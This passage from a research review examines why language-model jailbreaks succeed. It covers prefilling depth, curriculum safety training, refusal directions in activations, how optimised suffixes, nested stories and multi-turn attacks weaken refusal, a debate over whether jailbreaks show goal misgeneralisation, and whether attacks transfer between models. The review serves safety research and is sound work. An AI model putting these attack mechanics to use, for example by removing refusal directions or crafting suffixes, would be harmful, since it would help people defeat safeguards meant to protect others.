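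Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) ran a harder version of this test in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They prefilled harmful answers of up to 2,500 tokens and checked whether the model refused within the next 50. Ordinary models almost never did. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with the deeper training refused between 47% and 61% of requests on four benchmarks, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, which they regard as deeply aligned, refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens. They conclude that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the answer.

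That is a little harsh. If the Gemma version was trained on openings of at most 100 tokens, as in the original experiment, refusing about half the time after 500 tokens is substantial generalisation. Other results are stronger evidence against the deeper training. An automated search for natural-language jailbreaks succeeded on 94% of requests to the model with deeper training and 92% of requests to ordinary Gemma. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless data also cut the trained model's refusals after 100 prefilled tokens from 90% to 10%. Shallow safety training explains why a model doesn't recover once it has started a harmful answer, but a persona-style jailbreak first has to get the model to start one, and training in recovery may do little to prevent that.

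Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence that doesn't change the model's parameters. Chat software inserts a fixed marker where the assistant's turn begins. The researchers repeated this marker in the middle of a harmful answer and let the model continue for up to 20 tokens. Gemma 2 9B had almost never refused after 500 prefilled tokens, but with the repeated marker it refused between 79% and 94% of the time. At the same depth, the method restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%.

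A second version uses a linear probe to read the activations at the inserted marker and stops the answer if the probe detects harm, without waiting for the model to write a refusal. The probe caught nearly all harmful answers at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, including on a DeepSeek model that seldom refused in words. It reduced the success rate of prompt attacks on Gemma from more than 50% to 2%, and it wrongly stopped 0.4% of a set of harmless requests designed to look harmful. The prompt attacks were established methods that predate the defence, so attacks designed against the probe might succeed more often. The operator also has to control the software that runs the model, because anyone else running it could leave the check out.

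These results count against one form of the representation-level explanation. Midway through a harmful answer, the model's activations contain clear evidence of harm, and the model can act on it without new training when the marker prompts a fresh start. The model fails to refuse midway because it has learned to refuse mainly at the beginning of a turn.

The evidence is less clear for the moment when a jailbreak takes effect. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama 3.1 8B's activations immediately after the prompt, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped, and they separated only as the answers grew longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks exploit this early ambiguity. Harm is also easier to recognise in a page of harmful text than in a disguised request, so good detection later doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful. But a plot that compresses thousands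 of dimensions into two may hide differences between the conversations, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the activations lacked the information to tell them apart.

### Better use of the same safety data

More varied examples might still improve safety training, but so might better use of existing ones. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept the data fixed and changed the order of the examples. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, while penalising drift from a reference copy of the model.

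While preparing their data, Kumar and colleagues found the kind of faults proposed in surface-level explanations of jailbreaks. They started with 92,840 pairs of answers from two popular datasets. In one, people had only picked the safer of two answers, so 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, according to an automated judge. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, and people had often rejected them because they seemed unhelpful. Only 10,931 pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

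They then took versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other developers had removed the safety behaviour, and trained each model in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. A pair counted as easy if the model's answer before this training was closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. They gradually widened the pool of examples within each stage, and used the newly trained model as the reference copy for the next stage. They trained the comparison models on the same data in random order, with a fixed reference copy.

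To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues fed the models 200 unsafe answers and calculated how much safety training had suppressed each token:

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At positions 20 to 100, the average across the three models was 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after the curriculum. With natural logarithms, this means a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely after standard training and about 8,000 times after the curriculum.

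The behaviour also improved, but by much less than you might expect from these numbers. The table gives averages over three training runs. The capability score is accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

| Model | Success after 20 prefilled tokens, standard → curriculum | Mean success of five attacks | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% → 29.1% | 33.6% → 22.7% | 59.9 → 57.9 |
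| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% → 23.5% | 48.0% → 31.2% | 71.0 → 70.1 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 34.2% → 15.3% | 30.8% → 8.8% | 62.9 → 59.9 |

On Llama, the attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt worked about as well after the curriculum as after standard training.

Prefilling still worked on 29.1% of requests with Llama, even though unsafe tokens had become so unlikely. This is possible because the measurement covers particular unsafe answers, taken from the same datasets as the training pairs, and a model can avoid the exact words of those answers but still write something harmful. High suppression deep in a known answer is therefore a sign of deeper training, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will recover in general.

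Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the curriculum filled gaps in coverage by grouping test requests by topic and comparing topics that each made up less than 5% of the training data with the rest. The rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% on the rare topics and from 16.5% to 4.4% on the others. They stress that the drop was larger on the rare topics, but the two drops are almost equal in proportion, at 75% and 73%. Harmful answers remained about 1.7 times as common on the rare topics, so the curriculum strengthened refusal on both groups but left most of the relative disadvantage in place.

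This is real progress by the standard of the surface-level explanation, because better training on the same data protected models against requests the data barely covered. But these were gaps in the topics covered. The published attacks included no ciphers, so the study doesn't show whether refusal would extend to forms of text that the safety data never contained.

### Whether jailbreaks reveal a wrongly learned goal

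A forum essay, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues that attributing jailbreaks to missing data understates the problem. It disputes the view that capable models will readily learn human values because those values are everywhere in their training data. The rule against helping people cause serious harm is simple and common, and developers have strong commercial reasons to teach it. They don't reward models for giving recipes for nerve agents, so the training signal favours the rule. Models also often identify a request as harmful even while answering it. Yet new jailbreaks keep appearing after developers block the old ones.

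The essay concludes that models learn narrow substitutes for the rule, which produce refusals on familiar prompts but fail on others. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where the training signal is right but the system learns a different goal that happens to earn the same rewards. If the essay is right, each new batch of safety examples may just add another substitute.

The best reply in the discussion below the essay is that a model can have the right goal and still be tricked. Many jailbreaks describe false circumstances in which helping would be the decent thing. If the model had no moral rule, a moral pretext should make no difference, so the success of these jailbreaks suggests that it has one but accepts false claims too easily when applying it. The same commenter adds that a language model can play many characters, and that a persona-style jailbreak may replace the well-behaved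 assistant with another character without changing the assistant's values.

The reply works well for jailbreaks that tell a false story, but badly for ciphers and optimised suffixes, which give the model no false reason to help. The point about characters also doesn't make the system any safer. Andreoletti, defending the essay, answered that what matters is whether the whole model is safe. On this view, optimists have to show that developers can make the assistant so dominant that realistic attacks can't displace it, and jailbreaks are strong evidence that developers haven't done so.

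The experiment with the inserted marker is relevant to this dispute, although Zhang and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. A model that refuses at the start of a turn but continues harmful text in the middle of one behaves as if it had learned a substitute for the intended rule. But the marker may also restore the assistant character after harmful text has displaced it, so the result is consistent with the account based on characters. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers could train models to refuse requests in a few kinds of disguise and test them on very different ones. A model that has learned the intended rule should need few examples to refuse requests in every kind of disguise, while one that has learned substitutes should keep failing on each new kind.

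Even if the essay is right, it doesn't support the representation-level explanation, because it assumes that the model recognises the harm and attributes the failure to what training taught the model to do about it.

### Transfer between separately trained models

Explanations from safety training account well for attacks whose general method transfers between models. Most developers combine pretraining, instruction following and refusal in similar ways, so a prompt that sets these goals against each other should work on many models. Gaps in coverage can explain both why some attacks transfer and why others don't. The most successful cipher worked about equally well on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, probably because both developers had neglected it, though several other ciphers worked less often on Claude. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on GPT-4 but failed on Claude, whose developer had apparently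 trained it against role-play.

It is harder to explain why a particular optimised suffix transfers between models. Kumar and colleagues found each suffix on a model's ordinary release and tested it on another version of the same model. The two versions shared almost all their training, so success there is weak evidence about transfer between models from different companies.

Shallow alignment partly explains why jailbreak suffixes transfer between models. If the first few tokens of a response decide whether each model refuses, a suffix can work on any of them by making an agreeing opening likely. But this doesn't explain why a meaningless string fitted to one model's parameters would have that effect on a different model. A shared gap in the safety data doesn't explain it either. The gap explains why neither developer taught its model to resist the string, but not why the string pushes both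 models towards agreeing. Ordinary nonsense is just as absent from the safety data, and it usually leaves the refusal intact.

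## What jailbreaks change inside a single model

Researchers have compared a model's activations on a plain harmful request with its activations on the same request inside a jailbreak, to find out why an optimised suffix can make the model comply when random text doesn't. If very different jailbreaks change the activations in the same way, developers could try to repair or monitor that one weakness, but if each kind changes something different, a defence against one kind may do little against the others.

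### The refusal direction

Most of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models of 2023 and 2024. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after the instruction. The refusal direction at a given layer is the difference between the two averages:

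$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here H is the set of harmful instructions, B the set of harmless ones, and h(x) the activations for instruction x. The researchers calculated this vector at every layer and at each formatting token that follows the instruction. They kept the vector that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

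Suppose a model had only two activations. If harmful instructions averaged (5, 5) and harmless ones (1, 2), the refusal direction would be the difference, (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6). The strength of the direction in any activation vector is that vector's dot product with (0.8, 0.6), which is 7 for the average harmful instruction and 2 for the average harmless one. A harmful request at (6, 4) has a strength of 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2. Subtracting 7.2 times (0.8, 0.6) moves it to (0.24, −0.32), where the strength is zero. Adding (4, 3) to a harmless request raises its strength by 5.

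In the real models, removing the direction at every layer made them answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed the models' scores on exam questions and school mathematics, but it consistently lowered their scores on a test of truthfulness.

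Removing the direction had less effect in some models than the paper's title suggests. With the direction permanently removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in one benchmark without its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but to 22.6% with it. For Llama 2 70B, adding the system prompt lowered the rate from 62.9% to 4.4%. The Qwen models showed no such drop. The system prompt could apparently make Llama 2 refuse even without this direction.

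Arditi and colleagues also examined one optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. The refusal direction was strong on 128 harmful requests, with or without random tokens appended, but the optimised suffix weakened it to about its level on harmless requests. They traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the words of the harmful request. With the optimised suffix, they drew more on the suffix and less on the request. This partly explains how a nonsensical suffix can jailbreak a model, though the evidence comes from a single suffix and one very small model.

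### Several directions instead of one

The average difference between two sets of prompts is always a single direction, so it can't reveal whether there are others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for directions instead. Adding a direction had to make a model refuse more, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests, without changing its answers to harmless ones. The directions they found controlled refusal about as well as the average-difference direction, or better. Removing them also lowered scores on the truthfulness test 40% less on average.

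They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in which none has a negative weight:

$$\left\{ \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n \; : \; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\}$$

with the case where every weight is zero left out. In all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found cones with up to five basic directions. Directions sampled from the larger cones were less reliable, especially in small models.

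Directions at right angles to each other might still be parts of one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the original, yet removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions a and b count as representationally independent if, at every layer l,

$$\cos(h^{(l)}, a) = \cos(h^{(l)}_{-b}, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(h^{(l)}, b) = \cos(h^{(l)}_{-a}, b)$$

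where the subscript −b marks the activations after the researchers have removed b throughout the network. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths, so it measures how far they point the same way.

Several directions in each model narrowly failed this test but still affected refusal far more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original direction. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised prompt suffixes to weaken one of these directions, and the suffixes worked on 36% of requests, about as often as removing the direction itself.

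These results make a single refusal mechanism unlikely, but the number of separate mechanisms is uncertain. The researchers optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the original direction. The search may therefore have favoured variations on one mechanism and missed very different ones.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. The directions differed, and those for safety were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes these results to a core of features that all refusals share, plus others that shape the style of each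 kind.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Chat models refuse almost all plainly harmful instructions and almost no harmless ones. A direction calculated by comparing the two kinds of instruction could therefore represent either harmfulness or refusal, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell which. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts that the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. This comparison is more directly about refusal, but the two sets of prompts will still differ mostly in how harmful they are.

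*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal by looking at activations at different tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the formatting tokens after it, they clustered by whether the model refused. A model can comply with a request whose activations fall in the harmful cluster, or refuse one whose activations fall in the harmless cluster.

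The formatting tokens turned out to matter a great deal for refusal:

| Model | Refusal of harmful instructions with the formatting tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations directly. Strengthening the harmfulness direction could make a model refuse, so the harmfulness signal evidently affects refusal. But in a task they designed to distinguish the two directions, strengthening the harmfulness direction and strengthening the refusal direction had opposite effects on the model's reply. This suggests that the two directions encode different things.

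A jailbreak could therefore work by making a request look harmless to the rest of the network, or by preventing a refusal even though the network still represents the request as harmful. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites an early study which found that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. That result favours the second explanation, but other researchers have found signs of the first.

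### Evidence for a common mechanism

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a jailbreak vector, which represents how one class of jailbreaks changes a model's activations. Counteracting this vector also made other classes of jailbreaks less effective, even when their wording had little in common with the first. The researchers found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weakened the model's internal signal of harm, and they suggest that different jailbreaks may share this mechanism.

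The experiment is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But a remedy that works against many jailbreaks doesn't prove that they have a common cause, just as a drug that lowers fever in many patients doesn't prove that they have the same infection. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse to discuss even a harmless topic like yoga, so any change that pushes activations strongly towards refusal might stop a jailbreak, however the jailbreak had weakened refusal.

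In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on Qwen 2.5 3B, and did the same on Llama 3.2 1B. For Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, they used one existing suffix per question. They tested each suffix on questions other than the one it was made for, and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge the answers.

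They measured three quantities for each pair of question and suffix:

- **Refusal connectivity** is the strength of the refusal direction for the question alone.
- **Suffix push** is the amount by which the suffix reduces that strength.
- **Orthogonal shift** is the distance that the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose a suffix moves the request from (6, 4) to (1, 4). The refusal connectivity was 7.2, and the strength is now 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, so the suffix push is 4. The remaining movement is (−1.8, 2.4), so the orthogonal shift is 3. (The study doesn't divide the refusal direction by its length, which changes only the scale of the first two quantities.)

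Ball, Hasrati and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict whether each suffix would work on each question. The coefficients below come from a model that included all three quantities and their interactions. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when one quantity increases by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
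|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.43 | −1.37 | −0.22 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Suffix push | 2.46 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| Pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 2.4 on Llama 3.2 and about 12 on Qwen. Questions that initially activate the refusal direction more strongly are harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. The same three quantities also predicted which suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen. Too few suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 for a useful analysis of the reverse case.

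The meaning of the questions mattered much less. Similarity in meaning between two questions only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on both. On Vicuna, one standard deviation more similarity multiplied the odds by 1.4 or 1.5, depending on the measure, while on Llama 2 one measure showed a positive relationship and the other a negative one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the coefficients in the table, because they describe pairs of questions rather than question-suffix pairs. Still, they suggest that a suffix's success doesn't depend much on the subject of the request.

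The suffix push is good evidence that optimised suffixes work partly by weakening the refusal direction. It provides little evidence about other kinds of jailbreak, since every suffix came from the same search method. The measures of fit are also low, especially on Vicuna, so much of the variation remains unexplained. The orthogonal shift helped predict success on all four models, which is evidence against a single mechanism. It measures how far activations move but not in which direction, so two suffixes with the same score could have changed entirely different features.

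Almost any theory would predict that jailbreaks have a common effect on the refusal direction. If that direction largely controls refusal, most jailbreaks that get past refusal have to weaken it somehow. A better test of a common mechanism is whether they weaken it in the same way.

### Evidence for many mechanisms

For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the activations of five open-weight models to predict which attempts would succeed. When the training data included every method, the best probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

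Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and trained probes on nine at a time. On the omitted method, accuracy averaged below 70% on most models and often fell below chance. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

A simpler explanation for part of this result is that some methods succeed much more often than others, so a probe can do well by learning to recognise each method and its usual success rate. That shortcut fails on an unfamiliar method even if all the methods work the same way inside the model. No probe detected a general sign of jailbreak success, but one may still exist.

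Kirch and colleagues also argue that the relevant features are partly non-linear, so no single direction captures them. Their comparison of probes supports this only modestly. When they trained probes on one layer and tested them on others, a small neural network was on average 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe. Editing activations gave stronger support, since edits guided by non-linear probes changed the models' behaviour more reliably.

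In *JailbreakScope* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues studied how seven jailbreak methods affect particular components of five Llama and Vicuna models. They report that jailbreaks generally suppress components that produce refusals and amplify ones that produce agreement, but their measurements are less uniform than this pattern suggests. The table gives results for the most important refusal head and the most important agreement head in Llama 2 7B Chat, scaled so that 1 is each head's normal activity on the prompts that activate it.

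| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Prompt refined by another language model (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested story (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Evolved prompt (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Evolved prompt (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The nested story almost completely suppresses the refusal head and fully activates the agreement head. The optimised suffix leaves the refusal head unchanged and acts on the agreement head, while the two evolved prompts mainly affect the refusal head. The refusal head is only part of the refusal mechanism, so the suffix may still weaken the refusal direction elsewhere, as it did in Qwen 1.8B. But these jailbreaks clearly don't all act on the same components.

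The probe results were also mixed. In roughly the first ten layers, probes classified most of the jailbreaks as safe. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the jailbreaks share a core mechanism, but in Llama 2 7B the probes became highly accurate only from about the tenth layer onwards. In the later layers, where the probes are more reliable, they still classified the nested story as safe at the end of the network but classified the prompts from PAIR and AutoDAN as harmful again.

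Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers should explain jailbreaks one at a time. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that succeeds. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations down into features from a large dictionary. At each step, LOCA resets one feature at one token of the jailbreak to its value in the plain request, choosing the change that should bring the model's first word closest to a refusal. It recalculates after each change.

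On Llama 3.1 8B, about six to eight of these changes in the early layers restored the refusal on average. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted usually failed even after 20 changes. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine changes, and only in its later layers. Kumar and Ahuja judged refusal by the first token of the answer, so some restored refusals may not have lasted through the rest of it. They acknowledge that this measure sometimes fails.

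In one example, a persona-style jailbreak tells the model it is in a developer mode. Two changes in a middle layer of Llama restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code. The jailbreak had apparently hidden the harm and made the request resemble one for programming help. In an earlier layer, however, restoring refusal took five changes. The last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, a result the researchers could not explain.

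This example shows that a jailbreak can change more than one concept, but one example can't show how much jailbreaks differ. LOCA provides better evidence about where the changes happen. In Llama's early layers, it mostly selected tokens in the user's request. In the middle layers, it selected punctuation and the formatting tokens after the request much more often. Different jailbreaks could therefore disturb different features in early layers and still have the same effect in later ones, where the network combines those features into a decision to refuse. That would explain why a vector from one class of jailbreaks counteracts others, even though probes trained on some jailbreak methods fail on the rest.

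Multi-turn attacks don't fit the idea that jailbreaks work by hiding harm. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran three automated attack systems, which lead a model towards a harmful answer over up to ten turns, against versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Activations for harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as the conversations went on. The direction that separated them was only weakly related to the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. The harmful–harmless direction also differed between the three attack systems, although a direction taken from one system worked moderately well on another.

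Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. That conclusion may be too strong, because they measure how well activations separate harmful conversations from harmless ones, and a weakened signal can still separate them. A conversation could score well above harmless chat but well below a plain harmful request. They also note that late turns tend to state the harmful aim more openly, and the study is correlational. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the view that every jailbreak works by making a request look harmless.

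### Whether a weakened refusal direction is a flaw of training

Du and colleagues' experiments suggest that post-training creates the direction that controls refusal. If so, the effect of adversarial suffixes on that direction gives little support to the representation-level explanation, because different training might have produced a direction that is harder to disrupt.

The results on formatting tokens also suggest a flaw in safety training. Developers usually introduce the chat format after pretraining, so a base model has no reason to decide at those tokens whether to refuse. When Zhao and colleagues removed the tokens, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell by more than a third, even though the harmful requests were unchanged. A failure to encode harm does not easily explain that drop. The model had learned to tie refusal to features of the format, and training could in principle tie it more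 firmly to the harm itself.

Other findings suggest that pretraining supplies part of the mechanism. He and colleagues found the most important refusal and agreement heads in the same positions in Llama 2 Chat and in Vicuna, a separate fine-tuning of Llama 2. Two different kinds of post-training would be unlikely to produce this match by chance, so pretraining had probably already made those heads suited to the role. Kumar and Ahuja found that resetting features from dictionaries learned on base Gemma models could restore refusal in the chat versions. Neither finding shows that the pretrained part of the mechanism is the part that fails during a jailbreak.

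To find out which part fails, researchers could run the same jailbreaks through the base and safety-trained versions of one model and measure the harmfulness signal in both. This is practical because Zhao and colleagues found that signal at the last token of the request, which a base model also processes. The researchers would first have to confirm that the signal reliably separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones in the base model.

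| What the jailbreak does to the harmfulness signal | Where the weakness probably lies |
|---|---|
| Weakens it in both versions | The encoding of harm that pretraining produced |
| Weakens it only in the safety-trained version | A change that post-training made to the encoding |
| Leaves it strong in both, while the model stops refusing | The link that safety training built between harm and refusal |

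The nested story is a good candidate for the first row because probes on Llama 2 7B Chat classified it as safe through to the last layers. The multi-turn attacks look more like the third row. But none of these studies ran the full comparison on jailbreaks, and the answer could differ between jailbreaks.

A result in the first row still wouldn't prove the representation-level explanation, because better safety training might teach the model to use other signs of harm that the base model already encodes. To check that, researchers would also have to train copies of the base model to refuse some kinds of disguised request, then test whether the copies refuse other kinds.

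## Whether similar representations explain why attacks transfer

Experiments on one model's activations can show how a jailbreak gets past refusal, but not why the same prompt also works on a model with different parameters. Angell and colleagues proposed an answer in June 2025 and published the final version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They suppose that jailbreaks exploit flaws in a model's encoding. If so, models with similar encodings should share jailbreaks.

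To test this, they applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 open-weight models, about two million in all, and scored them with a StrongREJECT judge. The models came from three families (Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5) and ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. All date from 2024, so the results are only indirect evidence about today's commercial models.

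### How alike two models are

Angell and colleagues measured the similarity of two models' representations by checking whether both models place the same instructions close together. Researchers can't compare the activations number by number, because the vectors can differ in length, and even when they don't, the tenth activation in one model has no particular connection to the tenth in the other. Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset through each model and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. Two models count as similar if their lists for the same instructions largely overlap.

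More exactly, draw an arrow from each prompt to each of its k nearest neighbours, and let G with subscript f be the set of arrows for model f. The similarity of models f and g is the number of arrows they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$\text{similarity}(f, g) = \frac{|G_f \cap G_g|}{|G_f \cup G_g|}$$

Here is an invented example with four prompts, one activation per prompt and k = 1.

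| Prompt | Activation in model 1 | Nearest neighbour | Activation in model 2 | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | 0 | Cake | 0 | Cake |
| Bake a cake | 1 | Bread | 2 | Bread |
| Write a poem | 5 | Song | 5 | Cake |
| Write a song | 6 | Poem | 9 | Poem |

Only the poem has a different nearest neighbour in the two models, the song in model 1 and the cake in model 2. Three of the five distinct arrows appear in both models, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Multiplying all of one model's activations by 100 would not change the similarity, because every prompt would keep the same nearest neighbour.

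If each prompt has 100 neighbours and two models share an average of s of them, the models' similarity is s/(200 − s). Two unrelated models would share about one neighbour by chance and score about 0.005. The pairs in the study scored between about 0.15 and 0.6, which corresponds to 26 to 75 shared neighbours.

Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts so that the measure wouldn't depend on whether two models refuse the same things. However, the last token of the prompt belongs to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at such tokens reflect whether the model is about to refuse. On a harmless prompt, these activations may similarly reflect how the model is about to answer, as well as how it encoded the question, so the measure may still depend on behaviour.

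The choice of layer is a bigger problem. Angell and colleagues chose the layer four-fifths of the way through each model because similarity there predicted transfer best. A measure chosen because it fits one set of models well will usually fit new models less well, so the relationship they report is probably somewhat exaggerated.

### How well one model's jailbreaks predict another's

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues asked whether the jailbreaks that were strong on the first model were the ones that succeeded on the second. They measured a jailbreak's strength by the average score of the first model's ten answers. A jailbreak succeeded on the second model if at least one of that model's ten answers scored 0.5 or more.

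They summarised the match with a statistic called the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one prompt at random from those that succeeded on the target model and one from those that failed. The AUROC is the probability that the successful prompt was the stronger of the two on the source model, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\mu_{\text{success}} > \mu_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(\mu_{\text{success}} = \mu_{\text{failure}})$$

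where μ is a prompt's strength on the source model. A value of 1 means that strength on the source separates the target's successes from its failures perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 on the source, and only the first and third succeed on the target. Pairing each success with each failure gives four pairs. The successful prompt has the higher strength in every pair except 0.3 with 0.6, so the AUROC is 3/4.

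The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target. A high value means that an attacker could use the source model to choose which prompts to try, but not that attacks often succeed. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, and they were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1 even though 99.9% of the attacks failed. If 90% worked on the target regardless of their strength on the source, it would be 0.5.

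Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer between two models, which can hide a large difference between the directions. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found such a difference. Suffixes optimised for Llama 3.2 1B worked on Qwen 2.5 3B far more often than suffixes optimised for the Qwen model worked on the Llama model.

### What the comparison found

More similar models generally had higher AUROCs. Angell and colleagues found no pair of highly similar models with poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. If this pattern holds for other models, high similarity is enough for jailbreaks to transfer but isn't necessary, so some jailbreaks must transfer for another reason.

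The June 2025 version of the paper calls similarity a "strong predictor" of transfer. Angell (2026) called the correlation loose when he presented the work at a research seminar in February 2026. His description better fits the finding that attacks can transfer well between dissimilar models.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Six models make only 15 pairs, so a few unusual models could easily create or hide a trend. Angell and colleagues count 380 pairs in the full comparison because they treat each direction as a separate pair. Averaging the two directions leaves 190 pairs, which are far from independent because every model appears in 19 of them.

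### Other reasons for the correlation

Angell pointed out at the seminar that models from the same family were more similar to one another than models from different families. He suggested that they may share training data, or that developers may have trained one on another's answers (distillation). Models in the same family probably also share gaps in their refusal training, which could produce the correlation between similarity and attack transfer without any flaw in their representations.

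Of the 190 pairs of models, 57 are within families and 133 are between families. A correlation across all the pairs could come entirely from the difference between these groups. If every pair within a family scored high on both measures and every pair between families scored low on both, the overall correlation would be strong even if similarity made no difference within either group. The pairs between families are the better test, particularly if the analysis also accounts for some models being easier to jailbreak than others.

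Differences in the models' ability could also produce the correlation between similarity and transfer. A jailbreak can fail because the model is too weak to give a useful answer, as models with half a billion parameters often are. Two capable models will agree about which prompts produce useful answers partly because both can answer the difficult ones. If capable models also have more similar representations, similarity will predict transfer even if similarity has nothing to do with flaws in the encoding.

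Differences between the requests may also raise the AUROC for nearly every pair of models, regardless of what the jailbreaks do. Some of the 313 requests are probably more borderline than others, and most models will answer those more readily. Calculating the AUROC separately for each request and averaging the results would remove this effect.

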